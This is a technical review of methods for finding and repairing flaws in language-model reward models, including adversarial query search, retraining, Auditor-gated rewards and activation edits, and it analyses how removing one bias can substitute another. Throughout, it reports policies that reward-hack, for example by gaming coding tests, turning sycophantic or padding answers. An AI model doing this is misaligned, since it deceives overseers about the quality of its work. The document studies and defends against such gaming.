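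ReQueST chooses each imaginary sequence of actions $\tau$ by maximizing

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)$$

where $p$ is the generative model and $J$ measures how useful a label would be. This is the same kind of search as feature visualization with a prior, which Reddy and colleagues cite as an inspiration. They use four versions of $J$, which look for different behavior:

- behavior with a high predicted reward, which may be a reward hack
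- behavior with a low predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe states
- behavior on which four copies of the reward model disagree
- behavior unlike anything labeled so far

One task was to reach a goal on a square map while avoiding a trap in the upper right. The first demonstrations started in the lower left and moved up and right to the goal, so the reward model wrongly predicted that going farther in that direction was good. The high-reward queries landed in the upper right corner, the user labeled them neutral, and later queries gathered inside the goal. The final reward model recognized every unsafe state in the test data, and the agent never entered the trap. Two simpler methods used labels only on behavior an agent had carried out from the usual starting point. These methods never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time when started near it.

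Reddy and colleagues designed that test to favor imaginary behavior. When the agent started in its usual place, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes did worse. The users were also simulated by programs with access to the true reward, so they never misjudged a strange query. In the racing game, the best results came from restricting the search to behavior that was possible under the environment model, partly because a person would find the other queries hard to interpret.

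ReQueST needed fewer labels than random sampling from the same generator, but the search for reward hacks was not the main reason. On the map, leaving out the queries that caused disagreement hurt performance, but leaving out the high-reward queries did not. In the racing game, leaving out the low-reward queries hurt performance most.

### REFORM: the same loop for text

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, apply the idea to language models with a method called REFORM. To find false approvals, they train a policy $\pi^-$ on preference data with the chosen and rejected responses swapped, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each step, the program takes the $k$ tokens that $\pi^-$ considers most likely and picks the token $v$ that maximizes

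$$r(x, y_{<i}\,v) + \alpha \ln \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far. The result should be a bad answer with a high score. The swapped policy is a rough equivalent for text of the image generator that Booth and colleagues trained without bags. To find false rejections, the program starts from an ordinary policy and looks for likely tokens that lower the score.

Neither policy is guaranteed to write answers of the intended quality, since a policy trained to write badly can still write something good. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check how often the answers were as intended, but they retrained without collecting human labels for those answers. The search also scores unfinished text, which reward models don't handle reliably, and it picks the best token each time instead of sampling. How often it finds a flaw therefore doesn't show how common that flaw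 is.

For retraining, they selected the 5 percent of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier research suggested that these influence a reward model most. A bad variant counted as a failure if it outscored the chosen response, and a good variant if it scored below the rejected one. They added the corrected pairs to the data and trained a new reward model from scratch. This increased Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, and BeaverTails, a safety dataset, from 73,907 to 81,297. A competing method, RRM, which pairs prompts with responses to other prompts, used eight times as much data as the original dataset.

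The researchers then altered test responses by padding them, capitalizing or misspelling harmful words, or repeating harmful phrases. The retrained models usually lost less accuracy than the originals, though they did slightly worse on capitalization. Pathmanathan and Huang reported an average improvement in robustness of 35 to 45 percent in the version published at a 2026 conference. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on Helpful-Harmless and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these drops are about three and nine extra errors, which could be due to chance.

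Policies trained with the new scores on BeaverTails wrote about as fluently as before and were slightly less harmful, according to Gemini. This is encouraging, but the four alterations are familiar tricks that the researchers chose themselves. The repaired model's success on them doesn't show what a new search would find.

### Adversarial retraining mostly buys time

Bukharin and colleagues searched for flaws again after each retraining. Their method, Adv-RM, searches for responses on which two reward models disagree. They paired about 1,000 of these responses with better-than-average responses from the starting model, marked the Adv-RM responses as rejected, added the pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, Adv-RM no longer worked against the retrained model.

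Before reward hacking set in, policies trained on the repaired scores improved for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. This was the main benefit, since the best quality a policy reached rose only a little in the synthetic tests. The reward model's score on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3 to 84.0. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

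Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits because the attacks resemble one another. A sampler that finds more varied flaws might supply better training data, but their experiments don't test this.

### Gating the reward instead

Beigi and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and use their Auditor to reduce suspicious rewards during training:

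$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\, A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

$A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that a response is genuinely good. With $\gamma = 2$, a response with $A = 0.89$ keeps 79 percent of its reward, while one with $A = 0.21$ keeps 4 percent. Gating only works if scores are positive. A score of −2 multiplied by $0.1^2$ becomes −0.02, so gating would raise the exploit's score. Gating also depends on each prompt's offset, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined, so a developer has to set that offset first.

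They directly compared their method with retraining, for which they fine-tuned the reward model on the same exploits they had used to train the Auditor. The table gives results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Code gaming | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
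| Original reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the same exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Gated reward | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining removed a large part of each problem but also lost much of the gain in helpfulness. Gating removed more and kept nearly all of that gain. The policy still gamed 18.4 percent of coding tasks, almost five times the rate before reinforcement learning.

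Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks every response throughout training. But the Auditor doesn't change during policy training either. Another possible reason is that gating penalizes exploits more strongly than retraining does. The Bradley–Terry loss used in retraining nearly vanishes once a bad response scores a few points below a good one. Gating cut the average reward for exploits to 5–7 percent of its original value.

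The gated reward is also a new scorer, and the inputs it approves can still include exploits. The Auditor missed 5 to 9 percent of exploits, and a policy could learn to produce those. Gating with an Auditor trained on one problem only partly reduced other problems. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced average length from 347 to 178 tokens, but reduced code gaming only from 61.3 to 48.2 percent.

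### How much of the gain is extra data?

Retraining adds data as well as corrections, so a fair test needs a control group. He and colleagues included one when they tried to repair the biases RewardExplainer had found. In each pair of responses, they kept the one people preferred and rewrote the other to add a suspect trait, such as padding or forceful wording. After checking that the preferred response was still better, they fine-tuned the reward model on these pairs. They trained the control models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

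Each cell gives the scores of the original model, the control and the targeted repair, in that order. The first two benchmarks measure resistance to reward hacking and bias, and JudgeBench measures general ability.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2, 74.8, 77.8 | 62.6, 65.1, 70.4 | 58.6, 59.4, 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2, 76.2, 78.7 | 69.0, 70.1, 74.5 | 63.5, 61.6, 62.2 |
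| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9, 77.6, 78.0 | 75.8, 76.4, 76.6 | 70.7, 71.5, 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60 to 71 percent of the improvement. Without this control, targeted repair would have seemed more than twice as effective as it was. On JudgeBiasBench, however, most of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral came from the targeted pairs. The Skywork model, which was the strongest at the start, gained very little on either benchmark, and its score on RewardHackBench's sycophancy questions fell from 79.5 to 77.1.

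### Biases that a simple correction can't remove

Some biases can be reduced without retraining. In March 2026, Fein and colleagues proposed mechanistic reward shaping, which removes a direction from the reward model's final activations $h$. To find the direction for length, they average the activations for long correct answers and for short correct answers to the same questions. They subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1, which gives $p$. The edited activations are

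$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the score is a linear function of the activations, $r = w \cdot h + b$, the new score is

$$r' = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

The edit therefore subtracts an amount proportional to how strongly a response shows the trait. For example, with $h = (3, 4)$, $p = (1, 0)$, $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = 0$, the score falls from 10 to 4.

The edit worked fairly well for biases involving answer length, expressions of uncertainty and, in most of the models, an answer's position in a list. In an older reward model based on DeBERTa, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Developers had trained several newer models not to favor long answers, and these models now sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The edit reduced this problem too. Applying all three corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 only from 70.1 to 69.3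 percent.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. On questions that each reward model could answer correctly by itself, the five models preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user 24 to 63 percent of the time. Removing the direction for agreement made the models less likely to agree with users, whether the users were wrong or right. If $p \cdot h$ in the formula carries information about both agreement and correctness, the edit subtracts both, which may explain this result.

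Reward models' sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models may be just as persistent. Fein and colleagues measured correlations between style and score that averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles. They doubt that removing a single direction would fix this, because style is mixed up with content.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A repair can succeed on the trait it targets and still leave the policy worse, because correcting the reward for one trait can lead the policy to exploit a correlated trait. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, May 2026) names this failure and explains it mathematically.

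A simplified version of their model has three quantities, which are length, expressed confidence and true quality. In the starting model's responses, each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the matrix $\Sigma$ holds their correlations. If the reward is $c \cdot y$, the tilted distribution is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top \Sigma^{-1} y + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, c^\top y\right)$$

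Completing the square shows that this is another bell curve with the same correlations and with its mean at $\Sigma c/\beta$. Suppose the reward adds up all three quantities, so $c = (1,1,1)$. Removing the length bias changes $c$ to $(0,1,1)$, which moves the average of quantity $j$ by

$$-\frac{\Sigma_{1j}}{\beta}$$

where $\Sigma_{1j}$ is its correlation with length. Now let longer responses be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, and better, with a correlation of 0.5, while confidence and quality are unrelated. With $\beta = 1$, the averages for the optimal policy are:

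| Reward | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Length bias removed | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The repair removed the excess length, but confidence doubled and quality fell by a third. The reward for confidence hadn't changed, but before the repair, the reward for length had limited confidence because long responses tend to hedge more.

Lamparth and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real training run. They trained a small Llama model against Skywork-V2-8B and subtracted up to 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. Compared with no penalty, the largest penalty reduced average length from 204 tokens to 170. It also raised stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84, while lowering accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 56 percent to 41. The chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72 percent to 65. Accuracy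 on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left both confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the mechanism. Shorter answers leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy whether or not the policy also became more confident. The researchers also picked a fixed penalty instead of estimating the reward model's actual length bias. In the mathematics tests by Fein and colleagues, this reward model already appeared to penalize long answers, so it may not have needed another penalty.

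Other traits could shift in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, though sycophancy did not change significantly in their training run.

### Why a fixed test set can't detect the problem

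In the bell-curve example, the outcome depends on correlations in the starting model's responses. Suppose longer responses tended to be worse instead of better, with a correlation of −0.5, and length was uncorrelated with confidence. The same repair would then raise quality by 0.5 and leave confidence unchanged. The reward model, the repair and the test set could be identical in both cases.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting models and applying the same repair to each. The repair works cleanly on the first, works with a side effect on the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and overcorrects the fourth, which lowers quality. All four cases have identical scores on the fixed test set, even if that set includes perfectly accurate quality ratings.

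A test set can still predict the effect of the repair if it consists of responses from the starting model and $\beta$ is known. Weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score, estimates what the optimal policy would do, and comparing the estimates from the old and new scores predicts what the repair would change. The estimate becomes unreliable if the policy would mostly produce responses that the starting model rarely writes, and reward hacks are often such responses.

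Published repairs show the same gap between test results and results in use. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across all prompts together, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models ended up favoring short responses, and three had a stronger length bias than before. The same-prompt result matters more because a policy chooses only among responses to the same prompt. On mathematics problems, picking the highest-scoring of many responses became 3.6 points less accurate for one reward model.

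They also surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none had enough reported results to rule out substitution. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. In 12 others, policies improved, but too few other traits were measured. The remaining 13 were published without any measurement of their effect on a policy's true quality.

### What a repair must show

If the repaired reward model rejects the responses it used to approve wrongly, that shows only that it learned its new examples. A developer also needs fresh samples from the repaired model's approved set and tilted distribution, because a repair changes which responses are common there, as in the earlier four-answer example. An examiner should compare these with samples from before the repair and look for any trait that has become more common. This could catch a substitution that a fixed list of traits would miss.

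The developer should then search again with a method that played no part in the repair. Adv-RM stopped finding flaws after two rounds, but it can't find flaws that its two reward models share. When Beigi and colleagues trained policies against reward models repaired with Adv-RM, the policies still gamed 35 to 40 percent of coding tasks. A gibberish search like the one Zhang and colleagues ran on Skywork-V2-8B would test for another kind of flaw.

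The last test is to train a policy against the repaired model and measure the policy's quality with human ratings or questions that have known answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training from at least two starting models from different families, since the same repair can help one and harm another. They accept a substitute that takes less compute, which is to sample many responses and pick the one the repaired model scores highest. This is a reasonable check for common flaws, but it would usually miss a rare flaw that training could make common.

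Whichever test a developer uses has to measure traits that the repair didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. When they penalized length, the resulting policy's confidence rose. None of the 30 repairs they surveyed had been evaluated on that trait.
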